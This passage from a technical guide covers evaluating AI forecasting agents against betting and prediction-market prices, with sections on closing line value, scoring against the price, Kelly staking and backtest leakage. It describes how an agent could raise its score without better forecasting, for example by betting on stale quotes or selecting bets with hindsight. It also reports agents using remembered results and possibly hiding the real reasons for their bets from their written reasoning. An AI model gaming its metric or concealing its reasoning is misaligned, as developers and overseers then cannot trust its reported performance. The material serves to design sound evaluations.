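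For every 1% that a bet gained in value before the close, someone who bought it at the close lost an average of 0.46% on point spreads, 0.44% on total points and 1.04% on the winner. On these figures, a bettor keeps on average about half the closing line value of a point-spread bet and none of it on a bet on the winner.

Errors in the data could produce part of this pattern, because a recorded closing price that is too high exaggerates both the rise before the close and the fall afterwards. Whelan's NBA results also conflict with the pattern, since bets with 5% CLV earned almost exactly what accurate closing odds would imply. His data are at least nine years newer, and the market may have improved in that time. His CLV also includes differences between bookmakers at the same moment, which can be profitable even if later price movements are mostly noise.

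Other studies are divided. Bouchard (2019), in a student thesis on more than 88,000 baseball games, found that larger movements in the odds were on average less accurate, which fits the overreaction that Simon found in the same sport. In American football, Miller and Rapach (2013), in *An intra-week efficiency analysis of bookie-quoted NFL betting lines in NYC*, found that point spreads gained information during the week, between an early line set by one person and a closing line shaped by the wider public. *The Performance of Betting Lines for Predicting the Outcome of NFL Games* (2012) found no significant difference in accuracy between opening and closing lines, but the line moved by two points or more in only about 10% of games, so the study had few large movements to test.

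A developer therefore has to check how well CLV predicts returns in each sport, by comparing margin-free CLV with actual returns over several thousand past bets. Football also has to be checked on recent bets, because bets that seemed to beat Pinnacle's closing odds have returned less than expected since 2023.

The same comparison can expose a faulty backtest. Closing Line reports an average CLV of 2.89% and a return of 14.6% on 4,444 simulated bets. With the 5% margin the service assumes, accurate closing odds would imply a loss of about 2%. Luck moves the average return on that many bets by only about 1.5 percentage points, so it cannot explain the difference. Either baseball's closing odds were badly wrong about these games, or the simulation used information not available at the time. The service had already found and fixed one such leak, in which the model predicted April games using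 player statistics from the whole season.

Closing Line's live bets have had positive CLV but have lost money so far. Closing Line attributes the loss to bad luck over a few hundred games, but if the live CLV is also around 3%, the closing odds imply a small loss.

### How an agent could raise CLV without forecasting better

An agent told to maximise CLV can do so without improving its model by betting on stale quotes, which are odds that a slow bookmaker has not yet updated. Suppose Pinnacle cuts a team's odds from 2.10 to 2.00 after an injury to an opponent, and another bookmaker still offers 2.10 for a few minutes. A program that bets at 2.10 will have a CLV of 5% once the second bookmaker catches up, even if it has no model of football. Buchdahl describes 952 bets of this kind, on which the odds shortened by an average of 3.94%. He is right that luck cannot explain the movement, but it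 reflects the skill of whoever moved Pinnacle's odds.

Informed bettors may be unable to bet at some stale quotes, because the bookmakers that seldom change their odds also restrict such bettors, as Grant and colleagues found. Other stale quotes are errors in the data. In *Not feeling the buzz*, Clegg and Cartlidge (2023) repeated the study that used Wikipedia page views to find mispriced tennis matches. They reproduced its 17.3% return on 312 bets at Bet365's odds, then found that the profit came from one bet. The data gave Bet365's odds on Polona Hercog to beat Misaki Doi at the 2019 Miami Open as 5.50, when the best odds at any bookmaker were 2.10 and the average was 1.85. The betting formula staked 39% of its per-bet budget on Hercog, and she won. Without that match, the strategy lost 7.4%.

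A false quote distorts CLV even more, because it counts whether or not the player wins. Measured against the average odds of 1.85, the Hercog bet has a CLV of 197%. It made up about 5.5% of all the money staked, so it would have raised the stake-weighted average by nearly 11 percentage points.

To block this shortcut, the developer can take both the odds at the time of the bet and the closing odds from a bookmaker that reacts quickly. The program should count a bet only if the price is still available at the next recorded update, and discard any quote that differs from other bookmakers' quotes by more than a set amount.

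The agent could also take the best odds from many bookmakers and compare them with the average closing odds. If ten bookmakers' odds vary around their median with a standard deviation of 2%, the highest odds are typically about 3% above the median. An agent that chose teams at random would then have an average CLV of about 3%.

Kaunitz, Zhong and Kreiner (2017), in *Beating the bookies with their own numbers*, built a betting strategy on differences between bookmakers' odds. They used the average odds from up to 32 bookmakers to estimate each outcome's chance, and bet when the best odds were far enough above the average. For an outcome with average odds of 2.00, the best odds had to exceed 2.22, which is a CLV of at least 11% against the average. In a simulation covering 479,440 football matches, the strategy placed 56,435 bets and returned 3.5%. It placed every bet at closing odds, so it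 did not predict any price movement.

People cannot reliably bet at closing odds, so Kaunitz and colleagues ran a second simulation with odds from one to five hours before kickoff. It returned 9.9% on 6,994 bets. They then bet real money, and within a few weeks some bookmakers severely limited their accounts. Their strategy found good prices, but it contained no forecasting model to compare with the market. The developer can remove this source of CLV by taking both the earlier odds and the closing odds from the same bookmaker, or from the median of the same group of bookmakers.

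A third shortcut is to bet in markets where the odds tend to drift in a known direction. Whelan reports that betting early on heavy underdogs is the easiest way to get CLV in American college basketball, but that these bets still lose because the closing odds are so poor. Removing the margin may not fix this. In the earlier tennis example, proportional normalisation turned odds of 8.00 on an outsider with a 10% chance into a probability of 11.9%. If the odds close at 8.00 and an agent backed the outsider at 9.00, the bet has an ordinary CLV of 12.5% and a margin-free CLV of about 7%, but its true expected return is −10%.

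Moskowitz found that odds on teams with good recent results tended to shorten before the close, and that these teams then did worse than the closing odds implied. In bets on the winner across the four sports combined, the loss after the close was larger than the gain before it, although basketball alone did not show this pattern. An agent that backed in-form teams at the opening odds could therefore have positive CLV but worse returns than an agent that picked teams at random.

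The developer can measure the drift and subtract it. If all underdogs in a given odds range gain 3% between the day before a game and the close, an agent that backs them should get credit only for CLV above 3%. A simple program that always backs the team in better form provides a second baseline. The method for removing the margin should also correct for any favourite-longshot bias.

The remaining shortcut is to choose which bets count after seeing their results. *The Impacts of Increasingly Complex Matchup Models on Baseball Win Probability* (2025) tested a model on 43 games. The model's estimates differed from the odds by more than the margin in 28 of them, and betting on all 28 lost money. The paper then reports a profit under a stricter betting threshold. In *Beating the House* (2019), returns rise each time the betting rule gains a new threshold, because the researchers chose the thresholds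 that gave the highest total return on the same bets.

CLV is just as easy to improve this way. Suppose an agent places 50 worthless bets in each of 20 leagues, and the CLV of each bet varies around zero with the standard deviation of 0.135 that Moskowitz measured. The best league will typically show an average CLV of about 3.6%.

Missing closing prices can unintentionally change which bets count toward average CLV. The Odds-API.io document explains that a bet has no CLV if the bookmaker has stopped quoting that line by the close, which happens when the line has moved a long way. If lines mostly move against a model's bets, the missing bets will mostly be its worst ones, and its average CLV will look better than it should. A good model will mostly be missing good bets, so its average will look worse than it should.

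The developer should therefore fix the betting rule and the treatment of missing prices in advance, log every bet with its time and odds before the market closes, and count all of them. Closing Line uses a fixed rule that accepts a bet only if the model's probability is at least five percentage points above the market's. But it turned off its correction step after comparing returns in six rounds of tests, so hindsight still influenced which bets it placed.

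Even with a fixed betting rule, closing line value (CLV) is not a reliable test if the agent can keep revising its model on old matches. The agent can fit corrections to the recorded closing odds, just as Oak's agents fitted corrections to tennis results. This may take fewer attempts than fitting to results, because luck affects price movements less. CLV is a reliable test only on matches whose odds have not yet closed when the agent submits its final model.

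## Scoring a model directly against the price

Unlike closing line value, the gain over the market credits a model for being right where the closing odds are wrong, because it scores both the model and the price against the results. Foresight Arena calls this gain the Alpha Score. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov derive its expected size and how much luck affects it, which together show how long a test has to run.

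### What the gain measures

Suppose a yes-or-no event has a market price b and a model's forecast p, both written as probabilities. The outcome x is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The gain on that event is:

gain = (b − x)² − (p − x)²

If the event's true probability is q, the expected Brier score of any forecast is its squared distance from q, plus q(1 − q). The second part is the same for the model and the price, so it cancels:

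expected gain = (b − q)² − (p − q)²

The expected gain is positive whenever the model's forecast is closer to the true chance than the price is. If the price is 50% and the true chance is 60%, a forecast of 60% has an expected gain of 0.01, and a forecast of 68% has an expected gain of 0.0036. A forecast of 72% also moves in the right direction from the price, but it has an expected loss of 0.0044 because it is 12 points from the true chance and the price is only 10 points away.

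The formula has another form that will be useful later. Let λ be the share of the model's disagreement with the price that is right, so that q = b + λ(p − b). Then:

expected gain = (2λ − 1)(p − b)²

A model that is exactly right has a λ of 1, and its expected gain is the square of the gap between its forecast and the price. A model needs a λ above one half to beat the market. The 72% forecast is 22 points from the price, but only 10 of those points are right, so its λ is 0.45.

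Luck has a large effect on any single event. If the price is 50% and the model forecasts 53%, the gain is 0.0291 if the event happens and −0.0309 if it does not. Even if 53% is exactly right, the average is only 0.0009. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov show that the variance is:

variance = 4q(1 − q)(b − p)²

For an event with a 50% chance, the standard deviation therefore equals the gap of 0.03, which is about 33 times the average gain.

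### How many events a test needs

The CLV calculations used a test that a worthless model passes 5% of the time and a good one passes 80% of the time. By the same standard, the number of events needed is about 6.18 times the variance, divided by the square of the expected gain. For a model that is exactly right about events with an even chance, this simplifies to:

events needed ≈ 6.18 / (b − p)²

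Confirming a model's advantage over the price takes 275 events if the two differ by 15 points, about 620 at 10 points, about 2,500 at 5 points, and nearly 6,900 at 3 points. The Premier League plays 380 matches a season, so confirming a 3-point advantage on one yes-or-no question per match would take 18 seasons. Lopsided events require a smaller sample because their results vary less. If the true chance is 90%, confirming a 3-point advantage takes about 2,500 events.

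The gap between a real model's forecast and the price varies from event to event. If the model is exactly right and the events are close to even, the test has enough events once the squared gaps add up to about 6.18. A hundred events with 15-point gaps contribute 2.25 to that total, while nine hundred events with 1-point gaps contribute 0.09. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov suggest scoring only events where an agent clearly disagrees with the market. That would save work, but it would not make the test more sensitive for a model like this one, because events with tiny gaps add almost no noise.

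The calculation also assumes that the events are independent. Ten contracts on the same election may all depend on one result, in which case they provide little more evidence than one contract would.

Nechepurenko and Shuvalov publish a table of sample sizes. Every row uses a 15-point gap and even events, and only the average gain varies. The version below adds a last column, which follows from the formula for the expected gain.

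| Average gain | Events needed | Distance from the price to the true probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 5,567 | 9 points |
| 0.010 | 1,392 | 11 points |
| 0.020 | 348 | 14 points |
| 0.030 | 155 | 17.5 points |
| 0.050 | 56 | 24 points |
| 0.100 | 14 | 41 points |

A model that is exactly right gains 0.0225 at this gap, which is less than the gains in the last three rows. To gain 0.1, a model has to move 15 points in the right direction from a price that is off by 41 points, so the market would have to be very inaccurate and the model would have to correct far too little of the error. The small sample sizes in those rows therefore don't show how quickly a good model can be shown to beat the price.

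The event counts at the top of the table are too high for an accurate model. A model that gains 0.005 by being exactly right is only about 7 points from the price, and the smaller gap means less noise, so it needs about 1,240 events instead of 5,567.

The leaderboard in the same paper reports simulated scores and uses the names of real models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, as placeholders, so it provides no evidence about those models. It does illustrate that 350 forecasts can be too few to detect real skill. Three of the simulated agents based their forecasts on the true probabilities instead of the price, but their gains of 0.003 to 0.005 were too small to rule out luck.

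### Where a gain comes from

A model can beat the price by being better calibrated or by separating likely events from unlikely ones more sharply. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov distinguish the two with a formula that the meteorologist Allan Murphy published in 1973.

The developer first sorts the forecasts into bins, such as all those between 60% and 70%. The calibration error is the average squared difference between a bin's mean forecast and the share of its events that happened. The separation is the average squared difference between that share and the share for all events together. Apart from a small rounding error from the bins:

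Brier score = r(1 − r) + calibration error − separation

Here r is the share of all events that happened. It is the same for the model and the market, so any gain has to come from the other two terms.

Suppose a market prices half of its events at 40% and the other half at 60%, but they happen 35% and 65% of the time. Its calibration error is 0.0025, its separation is 0.0225 and its Brier score is 0.23. A program that replaces 40% with 35% and 60% with 65% removes the calibration error and lowers the Brier score by 0.0025, but it has no information about the events beyond their prices. Correcting the favourite-longshot bias produces this kind of gain. An improvement in separation is better evidence that the model uses information not already in the price.

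### Copying the price

A program that only repeats the market price has a gain of zero, but its absolute score looks excellent. In Pitcan's Serie A test, such a program would have beaten the team-rating model.

*AIA Forecaster* (2025), a technical report on an AI forecasting system of that name, examines earlier results from ForecastBench, a set of questions about future events. On questions from prediction markets, the leading language model was given the current market price. It scored 0.109 on those questions, while the price alone scored 0.096. Lower scores are better, so the model would have done better by repeating the price.

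The simplest remedy is to report only the gain over the market, which gives a copier no credit but does not stop an agent from copying. If a model that does not copy the odds trails the market by 0.014 in Brier score, as the team-rating model did, replacing it with the closing odds raises the gain from −0.014 to zero, and a loop that keeps every edit that raises the score will keep this one. The agent can then try small random changes to the odds until one happens to do well on past matches, as the best of 200 worthless models did.

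Another remedy is to withhold the price from the model. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?*, ForecastBench now gives market forecasts to models in its tournament group but not to those in its baseline group. The AIA system received no prices in its prompt, and its web searches excluded the largest prediction-market sites. A developer whose agent builds a football model can also remove the odds from the training data. This works less well if the model reads the news, because articles about a match or an election often quote the odds.

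Withholding the price usually makes a model's forecasts worse, but it can make them more useful. In *When Do Language Models Add Value?*, Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji (2026) asked four language models for probabilities on 4,974 questions that already had forecasts from prediction markets, groups of human forecasters or statistical methods. Each model answered once without the existing forecast and once with it.

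| | Forecast hidden | Forecast shown |
|---|---|---|
| Models' Brier score | 0.1017 | 0.0979 |
| Correlation with the existing forecast | 0.60 | 0.84 |
| Average gap from the existing forecast | 12.6 points | 7.2 points |
| Improvement from combining the two | 0.00153 | 0.00072 |

Giving the models the existing forecast improved their own scores but halved what they could add to that forecast. An agent that selected edits by Brier score would therefore have chosen the models that were given the forecast, even though they contributed less.

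### Whether the model adds anything to the price

The last row of that table comes from a different test, which measures whether the model and the price together forecast better than the price alone. The simplest combination moves part of the way from the price to the model's forecast:

combined forecast = b + λ(p − b)

The best λ is the share of the model's disagreement that is right, as before. The developer can estimate it by regression, using the average over past events:

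λ = average of (p − b)(x − b) / average of (p − b)²

The top line is positive if events happen more often than the price implies when the model is above the price, and less often when the model is below it. With the best λ, the combination improves on the price by an average of λ²(p − b)². This is positive unless λ is zero, so a model that scores worse than the price can still improve the forecast when combined with it. With a 10-point gap and a λ of 0.25, the model alone scores 0.005 worse than the price, while the combination scores about 0.0006 better.

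The combination test also takes less data, because it only has to show that λ is above zero, while the direct comparison has to show that λ is above one half. For a model that is exactly right, the combination test takes about a quarter as many events. If that model has a 3-point gap, the test takes roughly 1,700 events, or four and a half Premier League seasons instead of eighteen.

The developer has to estimate λ on earlier events and test the combination on later ones. On the events used for the estimate, the best combination can never do worse than the price, because setting λ to zero gives the price itself. With 942 even matches, as many as in Oak's tennis test, a worthless model would appear to improve on the price by an average of 0.00027. The developer also has to correct the price itself for favourite-longshot bias before the comparison.

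Tiwari and colleagues took both precautions. Their best single model had a Brier score of 0.0946, about 25% worse than the corrected existing forecasts, which scored 0.0757. Adding the four models to those forecasts nevertheless reduced the score to 0.0732, a 3.35% improvement. The models were open-weight and well behind today's best, and they answered from memory without searching for news.

Most of that improvement came from sources other than busy markets. The combination gained 0.0037 on Manifold and 0.0048 on INFER, a site that pools human forecasts. It gained only 0.0004 on Polymarket, and that gain could easily be luck. Across markets and human forecasters, the weight on the models fell from 0.20 in the quarter of questions with the least participation to 0.03 in the quarter with the most. In a separate test on 1,173 later questions, the overall gain was similar, at 0.0023, but the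 95% confidence interval included zero.

A stronger system, tested on busier markets, was less accurate than the price but improved on it when the two were combined. *AIA Forecaster* reports results on 322 questions from prediction markets with at least 5,000 contracts traded, each forecast on five dates. The system had a Brier score of 0.126 and the market 0.111. The best combination gave the system a third of the weight and scored 0.106. The five forecasts for each question share one outcome, so the 1,610 forecasts provide less evidence than 1,610 independent ones would. Even so, a developer who compared only the system's score with the market's would have discarded a useful model.

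The regression can also show that a price is a poor yardstick. *Prediction Markets Underperform Simple Baselines For Infectious Disease Forecasting* (2026) combined a prediction market's flu forecasts with those of FluSight, a project that pools forecasts from many research teams. The mix with the best Brier score put all the weight on FluSight. Beating that market's price would be little evidence of a flu model's skill, because a better public forecast was already available.

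### Benter's horse-racing model

The best-known use of this regression is in gambling. Bill Benter built a computer system for betting on horse races in Hong Kong, where the odds depend on how much money the public bets on each horse. His first model estimated each horse's chance from facts about the horses and the race. A second step then combined those estimates with the public's:

combined chance of horse i = (fᵢ^α × πᵢ^β) / (sum of the same product over all horses)

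Here fᵢ is the model's probability for horse i and πᵢ is the public's. Past results determine α and β. If α is zero, the model adds nothing useful to the odds, and the reverse is true if β is zero. If α is zero and β is above 1, the formula only raises the probabilities of favourites and lowers those of longshots. The model's contribution is therefore the full formula's improvement over a version with only the public's probabilities and a fitted β.

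Suppose the model gives the three horses in a race chances of 50%, 30% and 20%, and the public gives them 40%, 40% and 20%. With an α of 0.4 and a β of 0.7, the combined chances are 44.6%, 36.4% and 19.0%. At odds of 2.10, a bet on the first horse has an expected profit of 5% using the model's chances alone, but an expected loss of 6% using the combined chances.

This matters because a bettor who trusts the model alone will bet most where the model disagrees most with the public, and many of those disagreements are the model's mistakes. Grady and colleagues describe Benter's combination as a way to reduce this bias and find bets that really are underpriced. Benter reported significant profits over five years of actual betting.

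The approach is practical for developers because the agent can build its model without ever seeing a price. A separate program that the agent cannot edit can then combine the model's forecast with the price. The developer still gets a forecast that uses the market's information, and α measures how much the agent's work contributed to it.

### Why profit is a different score

Benter's success makes profit seem a natural test of a model, and under ideal conditions it is nearly the same test as the gain over the market. As the KellyBench growth formula showed, a bettor who faces no margin and spreads the whole bankroll across the outcomes in proportion to the model's forecast can expect log-wealth to grow by the model's gain over the market in log loss. John Kelly, a researcher at Bell Labs, derived this result. If the price is 50% and both the forecast and the true chance are 55%, the bankroll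 grows by about 0.5% per event.

A margin breaks this link. With a 5% margin, the odds on each side of the same event fall from 2.00 to 1.905. A bettor can now do better by holding most of the money back and staking only a fraction f of the bankroll on "yes". Kelly's formula for the best fraction is:

f = (rp − (1 − p)) / r

Here r is the profit on a winning $1 bet. The formula gives a stake of 5.3% of the bankroll, and growth falls to 0.13% per event. The margin removes three quarters of the growth, although the model's gain over the market hasn't changed. If the forecast and the true chance were both 52%, a bet would lose about 1% on average, so the right stake would be zero even though the model would still be more accurate than the price.

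Stake size can also turn good forecasts into losses. At odds of 2.00 and a true chance of 55%, Kelly's formula recommends staking 10% of the bankroll. Over many bets, a bettor who stakes 20% gets almost no growth, and one who stakes 25% loses about 0.7% of the bankroll per bet, even though every bet has a positive expected profit. Benter staked only a fraction of what the formula recommended because his estimates could be wrong. He also limited his bets because large ones would have worsened his odds.

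*Beyond Forecasting* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) isolated the effect of betting rules by applying five of them to the same saved forecasts from an AI agent on Polymarket. Betting $10 on every contract that looked underpriced lost 10.7%. Dividing the same total in proportion to each contract's apparent underpricing lost 55.5%, because the largest bets went to the agent's most confident mistakes. The paper's own rule, which filtered out doubtful bets and used a quarter of the stake given by the Kelly formula, made 15.9%.

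The forecasts behind all five results had a Brier score of 0.329. Answering 50% every time would have scored 0.25. Even on the contracts that the profitable rule selected, the forecasts scored 0.258, so the agent made money with forecasts that were worse than always answering 50%. The rule placed only 42 bets, some of them still open and valued at current prices. On 42 even-money bets of equal size, luck moves the average return by about 15 percentage points either way, so the profit is weak evidence that even the betting rule works.

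The table compares how many events each test needs when the price is 50% and the model's forecast of 53% is exactly right.

| What the developer tests | Events needed |
|---|---|
| The model is more accurate than the price | 6,900 |
| The model adds information to the price | 1,700 |
| $1 bets make a profit, with no margin | 1,700 |
| $1 bets make a profit, with a 5% margin | 62,000 |

Without a bookmaker's margin, a developer can confirm that a model is good as quickly from its profits as from the combination test, because both depend only on whether the model disagrees with the price in the right direction. A normal margin cuts the average profit from 6% to about 1% but barely changes the random variation in profit, so the developer would need more than 160 Premier League seasons to confirm from profits alone that this model is any good.

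## What the agent and the market knew, and when

A gain over the market reflects forecasting skill only if the model and the market had information up to the same moment. A developer can check this with three timestamps. The forecast's timestamp is the date of the latest information that influenced it, including anything the agent learned during its own training. The price's timestamp is when people could trade at that price. The result's timestamp is when anyone could first have known the result. The comparison is fair only if the first two timestamps match and both come before the third.

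Suppose a team's chance of winning is 50% on Friday and falls to 42% after an injury on Saturday morning. A model that has Saturday's news and forecasts 42% has an expected gain of 0.08² = 0.0064 over Friday's price. If the model has only Friday's information and forecasts 50%, it has an expected loss of 0.0064 against Saturday's price. Both differences come from the timing of the information rather than skill, and each is about seven times the expected gain of a model with a real three-point advantage.

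Information counts as known from the date it becomes public, even if the event happened earlier. Wang, Wang and Deng (2026), in *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows*, ask agents to forecast, as of July 1, 2026, whether the first estimate of British economic growth for April to June will exceed 0.6%. The quarter had ended by then, but the statistics office did not publish its estimate until August 13, so the question was still fair.

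Most violations of the rule occur in backtests, which test a model on past events as if they had not happened yet. Leakage is any information that reaches the model or agent but was not available at the supposed time of the forecast.

### Results the agent remembers

KellyBench is a backtest in which AI agents build football models and bet on the 2023/24 Premier League season. The season ended before the training cutoff of every language model that Grady and colleagues tested. They blocked internet access so that the agents could not download the results, but they could not remove what the models had already learned. GPT-5.4 wrote, "I know the actual result of Burnley vs Man City was 0-3 away". It added that it had to use a reliable model, and then followed the recommendation of the model it had built.

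Another agent might use such knowledge without mentioning it. Grady and colleagues describe how an agent could look for a betting rule that happens to favour Manchester City in that match, then present the bet as following from the rule. They expect such an agent to keep changing its rules in convenient ways during the season. They saw no sign of this, and most agents hardly changed their strategies.

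Knowledge of the season as a whole is harder to detect. The 2023/24 season averaged 3.28 goals per match, up from a historical average of 2.67, and more goals usually mean fewer draws. In the standard simple model, where each team's goals follow an independent Poisson distribution, this increase cuts the chance of a draw between evenly matched teams from 26% to 23%. The season had 82 draws, when 97 would have been normal. Football models usually include an adjustment that raises the probability of a draw. An agent that remembered the season could leave this adjustment out without its code looking wrong.

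The advantage would be large by the standards of this market. Suppose the odds gave draws their usual 25.5% on average, and the model moved 3.9 percentage points from the draw to the two possible wins to match the season's actual draw rate. Its Brier score would improve by about 0.0023 per match. Some of the shortage of draws may have been luck that nobody could have forecast in August, but an agent that remembers the season would still score better because of it.

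The finished model may be a small program with no stored match results. The leak is then in the agent's choice of inputs and settings, so a developer won't find it by searching the code for those results.

### Why an instruction to forget is weak protection

Grady and colleagues told the agents to follow a rules-based strategy instead of intuition, and threatened to ban them and wipe out their bankrolls if they did not. They think this was enough to stop agents from betting on results they remembered, because the agents appeared to comply and still lost money on average. But an agent could remember a few results and still lose money through bad bets on other matches. Grady and colleagues also warn that future agents may hide the real reasons for their bets, and plan to switch to live matches once agents start doing well.

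*Simulated Ignorance Fails* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how well such instructions work. The researchers gave nine language models 477 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, some resolved before every model's training cutoff and the others after. They told the models to use only knowledge from before January 1, 2023. If the instruction had worked, the models would have done about equally well on the two groups, but it removed only 48% of the difference in Brier score. It worked best on business questions, where it removed 91%, and worst on politics and geopolitics, where it removed 33%. The result for politics and geopolitics may be because the models had read so much about major political events.

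Checking the models' written reasoning did not solve the problem. When Li and colleagues asked for step-by-step reasoning, models specially trained to reason avoided mentioning later facts in 98.8% of cases, compared with 98.2% for other models. Yet the models trained to reason had a larger advantage on the older questions, at 0.097 against 0.067 for the others.

The later questions might have been harder, so Li and colleagues compared DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5.1 on questions from the last quarter of 2024, which fell before DeepSeek's training cutoff but after GPT-5.1's. DeepSeek did better, scoring 0.136 against 0.204. On questions later than both cutoffs, it did slightly worse, at about 0.23 against 0.21. Its lead on the 2024 questions therefore probably came from memory.

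The best protection is to test on events after the training cutoff, but the stated cutoff is only approximate. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) points out that developers publish the cutoff to tell users when answers become unreliable, not to guarantee that the model knows nothing after that date. Companies may also add newer information to a model's standing instructions. The instructions for Anthropic's Claude app reportedly mentioned Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2025, although the model's cutoff was November 2024. The paper suggests leaving a gap of a few months after the stated cutoff or using only events after the model's release date.

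A developer can also check whether the agent's language model already knows the results by asking it to forecast the test events without tools. Wang and colleagues did this because most of their models came out after the July 1 forecast date. On a scale where answering 50% every time scores 50 and perfect forecasts score 100, the best model scored 55.0. This rules out widespread knowledge of the results, though a model could still have remembered a few of them.

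### Web pages with later information

Developers often restrict a forecasting agent's web searches to pages from before the forecast date. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (El Lahib, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tested this restriction on 393 resolved questions, collecting about 100 pages for each through Google. For 71% of the questions, at least one page contained major information from after the forecast date, and for 41%, at least one page revealed the answer. On DuckDuckGo, the figures were 81% and 55%. A language model rated the pages, and its ratings exactly matched those of human reviewers on 76% of a sample of 134 pages, so these percentages are estimates.

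One question was whether North Korea would launch another intercontinental missile before 2024, with a cutoff in November 2021. The search returned a missile database that went online in 2017 but listed launches up to 2023. It also returned a 2016 article with a link in the margin to a story about a launch in December 2023. Checking the dates on pages would not always help, because one page gave 2020 as its last update but mentioned that Finland had joined NATO in 2023. An omission can also be a clue, such as a timeline of conflict between the United States and Iran up to 2025 that included no war.

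El Lahib and colleagues then gave a language model different sets of pages for 93 questions on which at least one page revealed the answer. With only pages that leaked nothing, the model's Brier score was 0.242, hardly better than the 0.25 it would get by answering 50% every time. With the pages that leaked major information, it was 0.108. Even occasional leaks can distort a comparison with the market. If a model forecasts as well as a market with a Brier score of 0.15 but finds the answer to one question in ten, it will appear to beat the market by about 0.015.

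Search rankings can leak information about later events even if every page predates them. Paleka and colleagues searched for "jan 6" among pages from before 2020 and got prominent results about US politics, though the date became strongly associated with politics only after the attack on the Capitol in 2021.

Wang and colleagues built stronger defences against leaks of later information. Half of each agent's search results come from an archive of news and Wikipedia pages that existed before the forecast date, ranked using only those pages. The other half come from the live web, where a second language model checks each page without seeing the question and withholds it if it contains later information or its date is unclear. In runs that used only web search, this model withheld 16% of about 303,000 pages. A more careful review of 3,087 pages found 14 that the first review had wrongly let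 through. Agents that used only the archive still got about four fifths of the full system's improvement, so most of that improvement did not come from leaks.

### Questions that give away their own answers

A backtest can include only questions that have already resolved, and this can reveal the answer. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a 2021 question about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to 100. A forecaster who knows the test is taking place in 2025 can work out that the answer is no, because she would not have turned 100 until 2026.

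In at least 3.8% of one published set of questions and 10% of another, the question's presence in the test reveals the answer. This is enough to create a large false gain. Suppose the market gave a 30% chance to an event with a deadline in 2036, and the event happened in 2023. A model that infers "yes" from the question's presence in the test improves on the market's Brier score by 0.49 for that question. If 3.8% of questions are like this, the average gain across the test is about 0.019.

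The choice of questions can also favour the model more directly. According to Wang and colleagues, Hindcast, a set of past questions, keeps only Polymarket questions on which earlier Reddit posts strongly supported the side that later won. An agent that reads Reddit will do better on those questions than on future ones, which nobody can select this way.

Football largely avoids these problems because leagues publish fixtures in advance and nearly every match has a result the same day. For other subjects, the developer should include a past question only if its answer would have been known by the time of the test, whatever that answer turned out to be.

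### Model inputs from the future

The agent may introduce leakage while preparing its data, without remembering or searching for anything. Grady and colleagues found label leakage in 7 of the 25 KellyBench runs, meaning the result, or something calculated from it, had become an input to the model. For example, an agent might calculate a team's average goals over its last five matches and accidentally include the match it is trying to forecast. The model then looks excellent on past matches but fails on new ones, because the goals from a match are not available before it is played. Closing Line's use of full-season statistics for April games was a similar mistake.

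Historical data can also change after the event. Paleka and colleagues mention Enron, the American energy company, which in 2002 drastically revised its earnings for 1998 to 2001. Many databases now show only the revised figures, which no investor had at the time.

The developer can catch many of these errors by deleting everything dated after a past forecast, rebuilding the inputs and running the model again. If the forecast changes, the original version used later data. This test won't detect revised figures that still have their old dates, so the developer should keep dated copies of the data.

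Closing odds can also leak later information into a model that is supposed to forecast a day before kickoff. They are a legitimate input for a forecast made at kickoff, although they are then also the yardstick. In the injury example, a program that copies Saturday's closing odds would have the same expected gain over Friday's price, 0.0064, as the model that used the news. If the agent's data file has one row per match with both sets of odds, the agent can make this mistake just by using every column.

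### FutureSearch's tests on past questions

FutureSearch, a company that builds forecasting agents, has tried to make backtests safe enough for everyday development. Its paper *Bench to the Future* (Wildman, Bosse and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test in which agents search a saved copy of part of the web instead of the live web. The researchers collected the pages for each question before anyone knew the answer, so the saved pages contain no later updates.

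*Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents*, by Liptay, Schwarz and colleagues, describes the second version, which has 1,417 questions that were open in October 2025 and had answers by the end of December. Each question comes with about 10,100 saved pages. The archive worked only for language models that had finished training before October. Claude Opus 4.7, which had a training cutoff of January 2026, showed signs of knowing the results, so Liptay and colleagues excluded it. Every such test eventually becomes unusable for newer models, so the developer needs new questions for each generation.

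Wang and colleagues note that FutureSearch's search tool ranks pages using live Google results, then removes any outside the archive. This weakness lets pages that became important later appear near the top, as in the "jan 6" example.

FutureSearch's *Iterating on a forecaster without waiting for the future* (2026) describes how the company uses the third version. It can score a change to its agent on 1,907 questions within hours, for about $2,000. The search server does not return any document from after the question's forecast date, whatever the agent asks for. The test has since grown to 2,386 questions.

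Every version of the agent answers the same questions, so the company can compare two versions question by question. This removes much of the luck, because a surprising result hurts both versions' scores. The company's best system led the next-best agent by 0.010 in average score, with a margin of error of about 0.003. Given that margin and the standard used for the earlier sample sizes, detecting a difference of 0.010 would take about 260 questions, and detecting one of 0.003 would take about 2,900. Many useful edits probably have a smaller effect than that.

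FutureSearch says that agents rank in a similar order on past and live questions, and Wildman and colleagues earlier reported comparable scores on the two. The company's best system on past questions, with some changes for regular use, also placed first among 163 bots in a live Metaculus tournament in summer 2026. This is encouraging, but it comes from the company that built the test, and one system leading both lists is little evidence that the others rank similarly.

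Agreement between rankings is also not enough to validate a comparison with the market. If leaked information improves every agent's Brier score by 0.02, the ranking stays the same. But an agent that would trail the market by 0.01 without the leak will seem to beat it by 0.01, because the leak doesn't improve the old market price's score. FutureSearch treats live tournaments as the final test, partly because a team that keeps adjusting its agent to the same past questions can overfit to them.

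### Choosing the price

The last price before a prediction market resolves can reflect months of news that the model didn't have. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (Douven, 2026) measures the effect of this difference. Douven asked 15 language models about questions from Manifold, a play-money prediction market, without letting them search the web. He scored the market on 208 of these questions, using both its price at each model's training cutoff and its final price.

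| Date of the market price | Market's Brier score |
|---|---|
| March 2023 | 0.230 |
| September 2024 | 0.204 |
| January 2025 | 0.142 |
| August 2025 | 0.132 |
| Final price | 0.098 |

Claude Sonnet 4.6, which had a training cutoff of August 2025, scored 0.273. It trailed the final price by 0.175 and the price at its cutoff by 0.141.

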